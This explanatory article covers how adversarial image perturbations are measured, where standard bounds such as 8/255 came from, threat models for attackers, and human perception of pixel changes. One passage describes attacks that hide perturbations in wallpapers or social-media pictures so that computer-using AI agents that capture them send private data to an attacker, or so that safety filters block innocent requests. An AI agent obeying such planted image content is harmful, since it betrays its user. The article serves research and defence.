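# The Size of an Image Perturbation and What It Means in Different Applications

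## Images as numbers, and how the size of a change is measured

An image perturbation is a change to the pixel values of a digital image. Perturbations became a research subject in their own right when researchers found that a neural network trained to recognise objects could give a different answer after a change too faint for a person to notice. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term for such images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that a network labelled correctly, computed a faint pattern for each and added it. The network labelled every altered picture they displayed as "ostrich".

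Since then, researchers have usually tested image classifiers against such inputs by fixing a limit on the size of the change and searching for the most damaging change within it. The limit is a single number, often 8/255, and a claim that a model is robust normally holds only up to that number. Whether the classifier should ignore a change of that size depends on who looks at the image, what the label is for, and what an attacker or the environment can do.

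### Pixels, labels and robust accuracy

A digital image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has one number for brightness in a grey image, or three for red, green and blue in a colour image. Most files store each number in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, from 0 to 255. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels therefore holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and one of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528. Many programs divide every value by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, which changes the reported numbers but not the picture. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses the 0-to-255 scale and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the 0-to-1 scale, so a limit of 8 on the size of a change in the first paper is equivalent to a limit of 0.031 in the second.

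A classifier is a function that takes this list of values and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network computes a score for every label, converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1, and returns the label with the largest number. The correct label is the one that competent people would give the image, including any changes made to it, or the one determined by the facts of the application. An adversarial example can be any input built to cause an error, but researchers often use the term more narrowly to mean a correctly classified image plus a small perturbation that makes the model's label wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original correctly but mislabels a copy that looks identical.

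Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public league table of robust models, defines robust accuracy as the share that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in an allowed set. There are too many perturbations to try them all. If each of an image's 3,072 values can take any of 17 levels, there are 17 to the power 3,072 candidates. Testers therefore run attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging perturbation, usually by following the gradient of the model's error, and count the images on which the attack fails. A better attack might have succeeded on some of those images, so the result is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For example, one network in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) scored 87.3%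 on unaltered photographs. With the same limit on the perturbation each time, it scored 56.1% against an attack that took one step, 50.0% against one that took seven and 45.8% against one that took twenty.

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter a model's label for a given image. The share of images that are correctly labelled and have certificates is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues warn that this bound is often far too low, especially when the developers did not build certification into the training.

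Both kinds of figure depend on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual options. The attacker may want any wrong label or one particular label, and may know everything about the model or see only its outputs. Threat models nearly always limit the attacker's changes by the distance between the original and altered images.

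### Four distances on four pixels

Subtracting one image from another of the same dimensions, value by value, gives a list of differences. Each of the four common distances reduces this list to one number in a different way.

- L0 counts the entries that are not zero.
- L1 adds up their sizes, ignoring signs.
- L2 squares the entries, adds the squares and takes the square root, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
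- L-infinity takes the single largest entry, ignoring signs. It is the maximum pixel difference.

The formula (Σ|vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) gives L1 when p = 1 and L2 when p = 2. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the formula approaches L-infinity.

If a grey image of four pixels changes from 100, 100, 200 and 50 to 103, 100, 196 and 50, the differences are +3, 0, −4 and 0. Two of these are not zero, so L0 is 2. L1 is 3 + 4 = 7, L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5, and L-infinity is 4. The table shows this change alongside two others.

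| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, 0, −4, 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| +4, +4, −4, +4 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, +50 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The changes in the top two rows have the same L-infinity size, although one alters half the image and the other alters all of it. The change in the bottom row is the smallest by L0 and the largest by every other measure. On the 0-to-1 scale, all entries outside the L0 column would be divided by 255.

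Papers use different conventions, which can confuse a reader comparing them. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once for L0 if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas *Foolbox* (2017), a toolkit for running attacks, counts each changed value separately. It also reports the mean absolute difference where others report the sum. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as a root-mean-square, which is L2 divided by the square root of the number of values. Their ostrich pictures had an average distortion of 0.0065, or roughly 1.7 levels out of 255.

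### What 8/255 permits, and how it converts

The limit on the distance is called the bound, which papers write as epsilon (ε). With an L-infinity bound of 8/255, every colour value may move by up to 8 levels in either direction, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because attack programs clip the result to what an image can hold. Any number of values may change. Brightening the whole picture by 8 levels uses the full allowance, and so does a fine speckle that raises half the values by 8 levels and lowers the rest by 8.

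If all d values change by the full allowance ε, then L0 is d, L1 is εd and L2 is ε√d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so the L2 length at ε = 8/255 is about 1.74. For a 224 × 224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, so the L2 length at the same ε is about 12.2, which is seven times as large.

An L2 bound is close to meaningless without the size of the image. Croce and colleagues use a bound of 0.5 for 32 × 32 images, which allows a change of about 2.3 levels per value if it is spread evenly, or 127 levels, half the range, if it is confined to a single value. In a 224 × 224 image, the same bound allows an evenly spread change of only a third of a level per value, which is less than an 8-bit file can record.

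L-infinity only partly avoids this problem. It allows each value the same change at any image size, but a larger image has more values to change, and the original argument for L-infinity was that many tiny changes add up. Croce and colleagues use L-infinity for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where models take inputs of different sizes. They apply a limit of 4/255 to every model regardless of resolution, on the grounds that the limit constrains each value independently.

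### Why the largest difference became the standard

To make the original adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change with the smallest L2 length that would produce a chosen label, using a general-purpose optimiser that needed many steps per image. They assumed that "imperceptibly tiny perturbations of a given image do not normally change the underlying class".

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used the precision of the data to argue for measuring a perturbation by its maximum difference. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range. If no value in a perturbation exceeds what the camera or file format would discard, a classifier should not react to it. This limit applies to each value separately, so it is an L-infinity limit, and it is much tighter than 8/255.

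Their second argument was about why such changes do damage. A simple linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Adding a perturbation η to the image x changes the output from w·x to w·x + w·η. An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can increase the output most by raising values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the output in the same direction, and the total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε at 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.01, the shift is about 0.96 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 47 for a 224 × 224 one, assuming that the weights do not shrink as the input grows. Random noise of the same size shifts the output far less because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

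This argument led to an attack called the "fast gradient sign method". For a real network, the method uses the gradient of the model's error in place of the weights, keeps only the gradient's signs and takes one step of size ε. This requires about as much computation as a single training step on the image. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a simple classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

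The linear account has not held up well as an explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examines the path from an image to its adversarial version and reports that it crosses many separate linear regions of the network, whereas the account assumes a single one. The L-infinity measure remained in use anyway, probably in large part because it is convenient. The images within an L-infinity bound form a box, so an attack program can keep its result inside by clipping each value separately. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the gradient-sign step many times, clipping in between. Mądry and colleagues added random starting points and trained networks against the resulting attack, and their version became a standard method for both attack and training.

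None of these groups presented L-infinity as a model of human vision. Mądry and colleagues said they chose their allowed set to capture perceptual similarity, but left "more comprehensive notions" of it to future research. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and used L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) finds that researchers still default to L1, L2 or L-infinity without examining the choice, more than a decade after the first papers.

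### Where 0.3, 8/255 and 4/255 came from

The bound for digits is the best justified of the three. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of grey 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They explained in a footnote that the images are almost pure black and white, with each pixel meaning roughly "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should tolerate changes within a range 0.5 wide, or 0.25 in either direction. They added that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Their argument is that the digits stay legible, even though a shift of 0.25, about 64 grey levels, is plainly visible.

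Mądry and colleagues then trained and tested at 0.3, without explaining the increase in the main text of their paper. They do identify 0.5 as a ceiling, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than that can turn every image a uniform grey and fool any classifier. Training difficulties may have kept their bound well below 0.5. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the same network at bounds from 0.1 to 1.0, and those above 0.3 failed. In a comparison in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018), the Mądry model does better than its rival at a threshold of 0.3 but would have done worse at 0.35.

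For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the bound of 8/255 also comes from Mądry and colleagues, who again gave no reason for it. For a while it was one of several values in use. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) uses 4/255 on the same photographs. Dong and colleagues list two CIFAR-10 models whose defences were built for 8/255 and one, which came with certificates, built for 2/255. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that papers typically tested CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255, and that 12 of 22 recent publications on robustness gave results at only one threshold.

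Early bounds on ImageNet were much higher. Kurakin and colleagues tried bounds from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale. At the top of that range, the fast method made pictures unrecognisable even to people. They restricted their later experiments to 16 or less because their own impression was that such changes "are only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". Three of the ImageNet defences in Dong and colleagues' list are designed for a bound of 16/255.

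The bound fell to 4/255 to suit what training could achieve. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) presents a way to train robust ImageNet models with less computation. It reports results for bounds from 2/255 to 7/255, with a detailed comparison at 4/255, and says that robust training becomes difficult when the bound is large. Later papers also used 4/255. *When NAS Meets Robustness* (2019) adopts it along with the training method. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports training at 2/255 and 4/255 and compares the results with the earlier ones. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) keeps 4/255 to match the original set-up, and *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses it "as per the common practice". Croce and colleagues use 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in their league table, and describe both as thresholds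 from the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

None of these papers reports a test with human observers. The closest they come is the remark about legible digits and Kurakin and colleagues' inspection of their own images. Duhme and colleagues say that researchers across the field often pick the bound arbitrarily and justify it by inspecting examples. They propose setting the bound for each model at the point where its accuracy falls to a third of its normal level. This makes comparisons between distances fairer, but it bases the bound on the model's vulnerability and doesn't account for what a viewer would notice.

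### Four meanings of "small perturbation"

The customary bounds matter more because writers on robustness disagree about what they represent. These writers use "small" for at least four different properties, and a change can have one of them without the others.

A change may be small in the sense that people cannot see it. Szegedy and colleagues meant small in this sense, and some attacks clearly achieve it. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one level. Testing whether people can see a change requires measurements on human observers, usually of the just noticeable difference, which is the smallest change in a given direction that an average observer detects.

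A change can also leave the correct label intact, whether or not the change is visible. The digits at 0.25 look dirty but are still recognizable as the same digits. Robust accuracy depends on this property, because a model is not wrong to change its answer when the correct label has changed. The property no longer holds at large bounds. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* includes demonstration images at 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.25 for a subset of ImageNet, and notes that changes of that size can change the true class.

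The changes an attacker can make depend on whether they control the image file or only an object in front of the camera. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel value, and Croce and colleagues consider pixel bounds realistic in that case. Someone who tampers with a road sign cannot change the background, and the camera has to register the tampering, so *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) describes physical limits on how imperceptible an attack can be. However, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed them with a phone and found that the classifier still got a large fraction wrong. Even so, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that many physical attacks give up the pixel bound and produce obvious, even strange, patterns. Printed spectacle frames that fool a face recognition system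 change a small number of pixels by a large amount.

Finally, "small" can describe ordinary variation in camera images, such as blur or sensor noise. Croce and colleagues test for this separately, with 15 types of artificial corruption at five severity levels. These corruptions are visible, no attacker chooses them, and the score is an average instead of a worst case. Good results on this kind of test poorly predict robustness to attacks. One of Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks made no errors under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but misclassified every image under adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058.

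## Deciding what the change must leave intact

Anyone who sets a limit on changes to an image first has to decide what those changes must leave intact. Some applications require the picture to look exactly the same, others require only that it still show the same thing, and some don't require anything to be preserved. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out the options for attacks.

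Gilmer and colleagues criticised the research on defences. They counted well over fifty papers that gave the attacker a random test image and allowed any change up to a fixed distance. Many of those papers cited security as the reason, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real security problem that fit those rules, and they could not find a convincing one. Goodfellow, whose argument for L-infinity had helped to start this line of research, was a co-author.

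### Five sets of rules for an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by their action space, meaning the inputs they can submit to the classifier. They ask whether the attacker can choose the starting image and what requirements the finished image must still meet.

| Action space | Starting image | Requirement on the finished image |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot tell it from the original |
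| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It still shows the same particular thing, such as the same person |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks to a person like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a certain kind of content, such as any cat or any advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None |

The size of a perturbation is meaningful when an attacker has to work from a given image, but undefined when the attacker composes an image from nothing, because there is then no original to compare it with.

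The usual test with a pixel bound comes closest to the rules for an indistinguishable perturbation, because the tester supplies the image and a small enough bound makes the change invisible. Gilmer and colleagues consider even this a poor match, because many changes that people would hardly notice exceed a small pixel bound.

Attackers who can choose the starting image may not need a perturbation. They can submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack". Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about one in eight unaltered photographs, so this attack would need about eight tries on average. Many defences lower a model's accuracy on unaltered images, which makes this attack easier.

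### Who looks at the picture

The person who will see the finished image usually determines what the change must leave intact. That person may be someone the attacker has to deceive, someone who doesn't care, or someone who wants the attack to succeed.

Gilmer and colleagues' clearest example of a willing viewer is the audience for a pirated boxing match. The pirate streams a pay-per-view fight to people who have not paid, while a program compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match. The viewers know the stream is illegal and will put up with odd cropping or a large border as long as they can follow the fight. Real pirates go further and film a television screen. These changes are enormous by any pixel measure, but they do the pirate almost no harm. The rules for content-preserving perturbations apply because viewers must still be able to follow the fight.

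The same rules apply to a harasser who wants to post compromising photographs of a particular person on a site that filters such images. The people who come across the photographs are neither helping the harasser nor trying to stop the harasser. Visible noise doesn't defeat the harasser's purpose as long as the victim remains recognisable. Checking only that the correct label is unchanged would be too weak a test, because if that label is "prohibited", a photograph of somebody else could keep it and still be useless to the harasser.

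A spammer who puts an advertisement into an image to get past an email filter has more freedom. The image can be anything, even obvious spam, as long as the recipient can read the message. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real example that a spammer composed from scratch. A pixel bound does not apply to it because there was no starting image to change.

In their face-recognition case, what the change must leave intact depends on whether the building has guards. Several people are banned from the building and want to get any one of the group inside. Cameras compare every face with the list of banned people. The guards check that everyone's face is visible and watch for strange behaviour, but they do not know what the banned people look like. The intruder can therefore wear any disguise that passes for a real, mostly uncovered face, however much it differs from the intruder's own. If there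 are no guards, the disguise does not have to look like a face.

Like the intruder at an unguarded door, a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone with a mask has nobody watching, so the mask can look ridiculous. The thief still has to make a physical object that works in front of the phone's sensors, but Gilmer and colleagues treat that as a separate constraint that comes from the attacker's tools.

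Sometimes the person who sees the altered image is the target of the attack. A phishing page, which imitates a real company's site to steal passwords, has to get past an automatic detector and then convince the person who opens it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) tested the second step with 470 people. Each participant judged 15 screenshots, which included both legitimate and phishing pages. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw phishing pages altered to evade a detector.

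Participants recognised 51% of the unaltered phishing pages and 85% of those with a few typing errors added. They recognised between 50% and 56% of pages altered with a new background image, a row of extra pictures at the bottom or a password shown in plain text, which was not statistically different from the rate for unaltered pages. A new background changes far more pixels than a typing error does, yet only 3 of the 89 comments that the researchers analysed on those pages mentioned it. The participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people in ordinary life would probably catch fewer pages of every kind. The comparison between alterations shows that the amount of visual change is a bad guide to what raises suspicion.

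The viewer may also be a specialist who checks some parts of an input more closely than others. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) consider a bank customer who falsifies a loan application to mislead the bank's model. A loan officer will check the stated income closely but barely look at the number of pets, so the researchers multiply the change in each field by the field's importance before measuring its size. Their attack made changes about 1.7 times as large as those of a standard attack, averaged over four sets of financial records, but smaller than the standard attack's once weighted. The weights came from each field's correlation with the outcome and no loan officers took part, so the experiment supports weighting by attention but does not show that these weights were right.

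### The stop sign and the cheaper attack

Papers on defences most often cite the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Other drivers and pedestrians will see the sign, but few of them would do anything about a sticker or some scratches. The attacker can therefore make large, visible changes, such as the stickers in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*.

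Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that an attacker has easier options than a small perturbation. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it down. None of this takes any knowledge of machine learning, and a fallen sign stays unreadable in any light and from any angle. A small perturbation takes expertise and may fail on the car's actual system. Cars have to handle missing signs safely anyway, because some signs blow over in the wind and some junctions that should have one don't. They argue that making a classifier worse at reading ordinary signs so that it resists tiny perturbations may not be worthwhile.

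Later tests on real cars support the point about expertise and failure. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sticker attacks on the sign-reading systems of four commercial car models. Of the 30 combinations of sign, attack and car they tested, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One likely reason is that many of these systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so stickers that hide a sign have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. But the stickers worked every time in some combinations, so manufacturers can't dismiss them.

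The argument about effort also has a gap, because people notice a fallen sign and put it back up, whereas a sticker might stay for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety would strengthen some attacks on signs but deny that the attacker needs it.

Some attacks on signs do the reverse and make a car detect a stop sign where people see something else. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a study in which 121 people judged what each design showed and whether it looked realistic. One design looked realistic to 63% of them, but 68% read it as a stop sign. It aroused little suspicion but failed as an attack, because most people saw the same sign the car detected. An assessor therefore needs to measure both how realistic a design looks and what people think it shows.

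Two other popular examples fail for a different reason. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, and a fraudster might alter a cheque so that a bank machine reads a larger sum. In both cases a person may check the image later, and an invisible change works against the attacker because that person can still read the right number. Gilmer and colleagues expect the driver to prefer mud on the plate or a spray that overexposes the photograph, and the fraudster to prefer a conventional forgery that also deceives the bank teller.

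Evidence about real attackers supports the same conclusion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They then obtained data on about 9,000 pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Among the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades. They acknowledge that they cannot prove real attackers never use gradients, and an attack that nobody notices is also unlikely to reach a public database. The phishing pages are better evidence because the company collected them whether or not anyone had complained.

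### Looking for an attack that needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with an indistinguishable change, but "were unable to find a compelling example". They conceded that an attacker would often benefit from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. However, if a defence stops only invisible changes, an attacker who merely prefers them can still use a visible change or another starting image.

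Researchers have since proposed several candidates. The earliest came within months, in *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018), which answered the critique directly. The paper studied ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and called them "a perfect example" of a case where the usual rules fit. An advertising network has to get a particular advertisement past the blocker and cannot keep trying others until one gets through. It can download the blocker and study it in advance. The paper also says that the user should be oblivious to the attack.

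The first reason is good because it gives the attacker a fixed starting image. The need for an oblivious user is less convincing. Someone who has installed an ad-blocker and sees an advertisement already knows that the blocker has failed. Faint visible noise would not defeat the attack, although the ad network has commercial reasons to avoid making the advertisement uglier. Secrecy matters more in another of the paper's scenarios, where a Facebook user posts an altered picture that causes the blocker to hide somebody else's post, but that attacker is free to choose the picture rather than having to start from a fixed one.

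Newer AI systems have produced similar cases. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) attack programs that operate a computer for a user by taking screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes. They alter a desktop wallpaper or a picture on social media so that a program that captures it carries out harmful actions, such as sending private data to the attacker. They limit the maximum pixel difference so that the picture looks harmless to the user. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) uses the same kind of limit in an attack on the safety filters of AI services. The attacker spreads altered but innocent pictures online, and when people include one in a request, the filter blocks it as unsafe. The pictures have to look normal because users choose which ones to pick up.

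In both cases the attacker benefits greatly from a change that nobody sees, but the picture only has to look unremarkable, because the user has never seen the original wallpaper or photograph. The attacker could also have started from any image, and a grainy photograph or heavily textured design might hide a large perturbation well. These attacks therefore fall under the rules for a non-suspicious input.

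Making an altered image look unremarkable can still be hard. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six attacks that ignore pixel bounds. Three change an image's colours, and three rework it with diffusion models, a type of image generator. The researchers asked 346 people to rate how modified each picture looked, then compared the average rating for altered pictures with the average for real ones from the same collection. None of the six attacks passed. The test measures whether pictures look suspicious, and it is fairly lenient because participants did not compare each picture with its own original. An attacker with a watchful audience might reasonably return to small pixel changes, because a small pixel bound is sufficient to avoid notice, even though it is not the only way.

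Small changes can also remain effective when photographed, as they did in Kurakin and colleagues' printed images. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* reports changes within a small L-infinity bound that reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. An invisible physical attack is therefore possible, but this does not show that any attacker would have to use one.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes the case that comes closest to truly requiring an invisible change. A dishonest printer adds marks that a scanner reads as a vote, but the voter must see an empty bubble. The voter can compare that bubble with the others on the ballot, which should all look the same. Even so, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the voter not suspect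 a filled bubble or tampering, and a speck that looks like poor printing might meet that condition.

Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 claim is therefore a little too strong today, at least for ballots. Their broader point has held up better, because in most of the later candidates the attacker wants to avoid suspicion, and an invisible change is one convenient way to do that.

### How the choice of rules changes a result

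The choice between these rules can turn a good robustness score into a bad one. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, which at the time had withstood many attacks within its L-infinity bound of 0.3. They tested the same classifier under a different rule, which required only that a person could still read the original digit.

The first attack left the digit unchanged and altered the background. The digit was defined as every pixel with a value above 0.7, on a 0-to-1 scale, plus all pixels within two steps of such a pixel. The attack could set the remaining pixels to any value, and the classifier got every altered image wrong. The second attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle and needed no knowledge of the model. Half the time, it produced an error within six tries.

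A larger bound would not have fixed the test. The altered images were so far from the originals, by all the usual distance measures, that a bound large enough to include them would also have included images of other digits. A classifier that gave the same answer for every image within that bound could not label them all correctly. A picture of a 7 can change a lot in some directions and stay legible, but only a little in others, so no single distance from it describes the set of legible 7s.

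### Accidents have frequencies

For accidental changes such as sensor noise, file compression and fog, an assessor needs to know which ones occur where the system will run, how often they occur, and how many errors each causes. Whether a person can see the change does not matter. A traffic camera, for example, has to work even in obvious fog.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how nine such changes, including JPEG compression, altered brightness, fog and noise, affect large general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Meta. These models turn a picture into a list of numbers that other programs use. One kind of blur, which imitates a view through textured glass, cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier built on such a model by 9.4%. Following earlier work, the researchers chose the strength of each change to reflect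 realistic editing. Their ranges cover plausible changes but not how often each one occurs, which depends on the application, so an assessor has to get the frequencies from local records.

The frequencies then serve as weights. If a camera's classifier misclassifies 4% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, and 5% of its images are foggy, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 30%, or 5.3%. A worst-case test would give 30%, which is the right number for someone who has to drive in fog but overstates the share of images the system will get wrong over a year.

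In a passage of the 2018 paper that gives his own view, Goodfellow argued for treating attacks in a similar way. It is too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever appear, and too pessimistic to assume that every input comes from one. Suppose that a robust model raises the error rate on ordinary images from 5% to 8% and lowers it on attacked images from 95% to 40%. If a share p of all inputs comes from attackers, the robust model makes fewer errors overall when 55p is greater than 3(1 − p), that is, when p is above about 5.2%. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, one robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice, however common the attacks.

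Such a figure needs more careful interpretation for attacks than for weather, because attackers repeat whatever works, while the frequency of fog does not depend on how well a classifier handles it. The 7.1% is also based on one particular ten-step attack within an L-infinity bound, and a stronger attack would change the error rates used to calculate it.

### From an application to a meaning of "small"

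The answers to the following questions determine which sense of "small perturbation" an application needs. Some applications need more than one sense. The questions do not apply to researchers who want a shared bound for comparing defences.

1. Does anyone gain from the error? If nobody does, "small" means within the ordinary variation of the camera, the files and the surroundings, and the assessor should find out how often each kind of change occurs. The remaining questions apply when somebody does gain.
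2. Must the altered image still show a particular thing, as with the boxing match or the harasser's photograph? If so, "small" means that this content, or the correct label, survives, however visible the change is.
3. Will anyone see the image who could stop the attack and would want to? If not, as with the stolen phone, visibility sets no limit. "Small" can then only mean within the attacker's reach, which depends on what they can upload, print, wear or knock over.
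4. What can that person compare the image with? Someone who has the original, or an identical copy such as the next bubble on a ballot, may notice a very slight difference, so "small" means too faint to see. Someone with nothing to compare it with will notice only what looks out of place. Their suspicion is then one more limit on what the attacker can do, and the assessor has to measure it by showing people the altered images on their own.

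## Finding out whether people can see the change

When an application requires a change to be invisible, or at least unremarkable, someone has to check what viewers notice. The bound is not enough to determine this, because it is measured in levels in a file, while people respond to light from a screen or a page. A change of 8 levels can be obvious in one part of a picture and invisible in another.

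### From file levels to light

Most images on the web follow the sRGB standard, which sets how much light a screen should emit for each level. For levels above 10, the light as a share of white is ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, where V is the level divided by 255. For levels of 10 and below, the standard uses a straight line. The table applies the formula to three grey patches, each brightened by 8 levels. Luminance is the amount of light, weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each wavelength.

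| Change in level | Luminance before (% of white) | Luminance after (% of white) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 28 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 66% |
| 128 to 136 | 21.6 | 24.6 | 14% |
| 240 to 248 | 87.1 | 93.9 | 8% |

The relative increase in light is a better guide to what people see than the absolute increase, which is largest in the bright patch. *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images* (Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler, 2023) summarises earlier experiments in which people looked for a pattern against natural backgrounds. The minimum strength at which people could detect the pattern rose in proportion to the luminance of the background. Other things being equal, a change of 8 levels should therefore be easier to see in a shadow than in a bright sky.

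Light in the room can weaken this effect, because the screen reflects some of it and this adds the same amount of light to every pixel. If the reflection equals 1% of white, the step from 20 to 28 raises the luminance by 27% instead of 66%, while the step from 128 to 136 still raises it by 13%. A change in a dark picture might therefore go unnoticed in a test in a bright office but be noticeable at home in the evening.

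Colour matters too, because the three colour values contribute unequally to luminance. In the sRGB standard, green supplies about 72% of the luminance of white, red 21% and blue 7%. Adding 8 levels to just one colour value of the mid-grey patch raises its luminance by 10% for green, 3% for red and 1% for blue, although all three changes are the same size in L-infinity. Each change also tints the patch slightly, which viewers may notice, so luminance alone does not determine whether the change is visible.

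### Patterns, distance and texture

A perturbation is usually a pattern, and its fineness affects whether people see it. Vision scientists measure fineness by spatial frequency, the number of light-and-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. One degree is roughly the width of a little finger at arm's length. According to *How the window of visibility varies around polar angle*, people are typically most sensitive to contrast at middle frequencies. So a very gradual brightening across a picture and a very fine speckle are both harder to see than medium-sized blotches with the same maximum pixel difference.

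The noise's spatial frequency depends on the viewing distance and the size of the picture. On a desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch, seen from 60 cm, one degree of the visual field covers about 40 pixels. Noise that alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next then has 20 cycles per degree, which is much finer than the eye sees best. If the viewer enlarges the picture four times, the same noise has 5 cycles per degree and is much easier to see. If the viewer instead moves back to about 1.4 m, one degree covers 94 pixels and the finest noise disappears, though any coarser blotches may not. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) reports this limit of 94 pixels per degree, measured with a sliding display, and it is higher than vision scientists had believed.

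CIFAR-10 images are hard to show to people without enlarging them. At its natural size on that monitor, a 32 × 32 photograph would span less than one degree of visual angle. Experimenters therefore have to choose a magnification, which partly determines whether a change of 8/255 is visible.

Researchers can estimate some of these effects without a new experiment. *castleCSF* (Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2024) combined measurements from 18 studies into one formula. It predicts how sensitive people are to a pattern from the luminance and the pattern's colour, area, spatial frequency, flicker and distance from the centre of gaze. The prediction is a useful first guess for noise on a clear sky or a blank wall, but most photographs also contain texture, which can hide noise.

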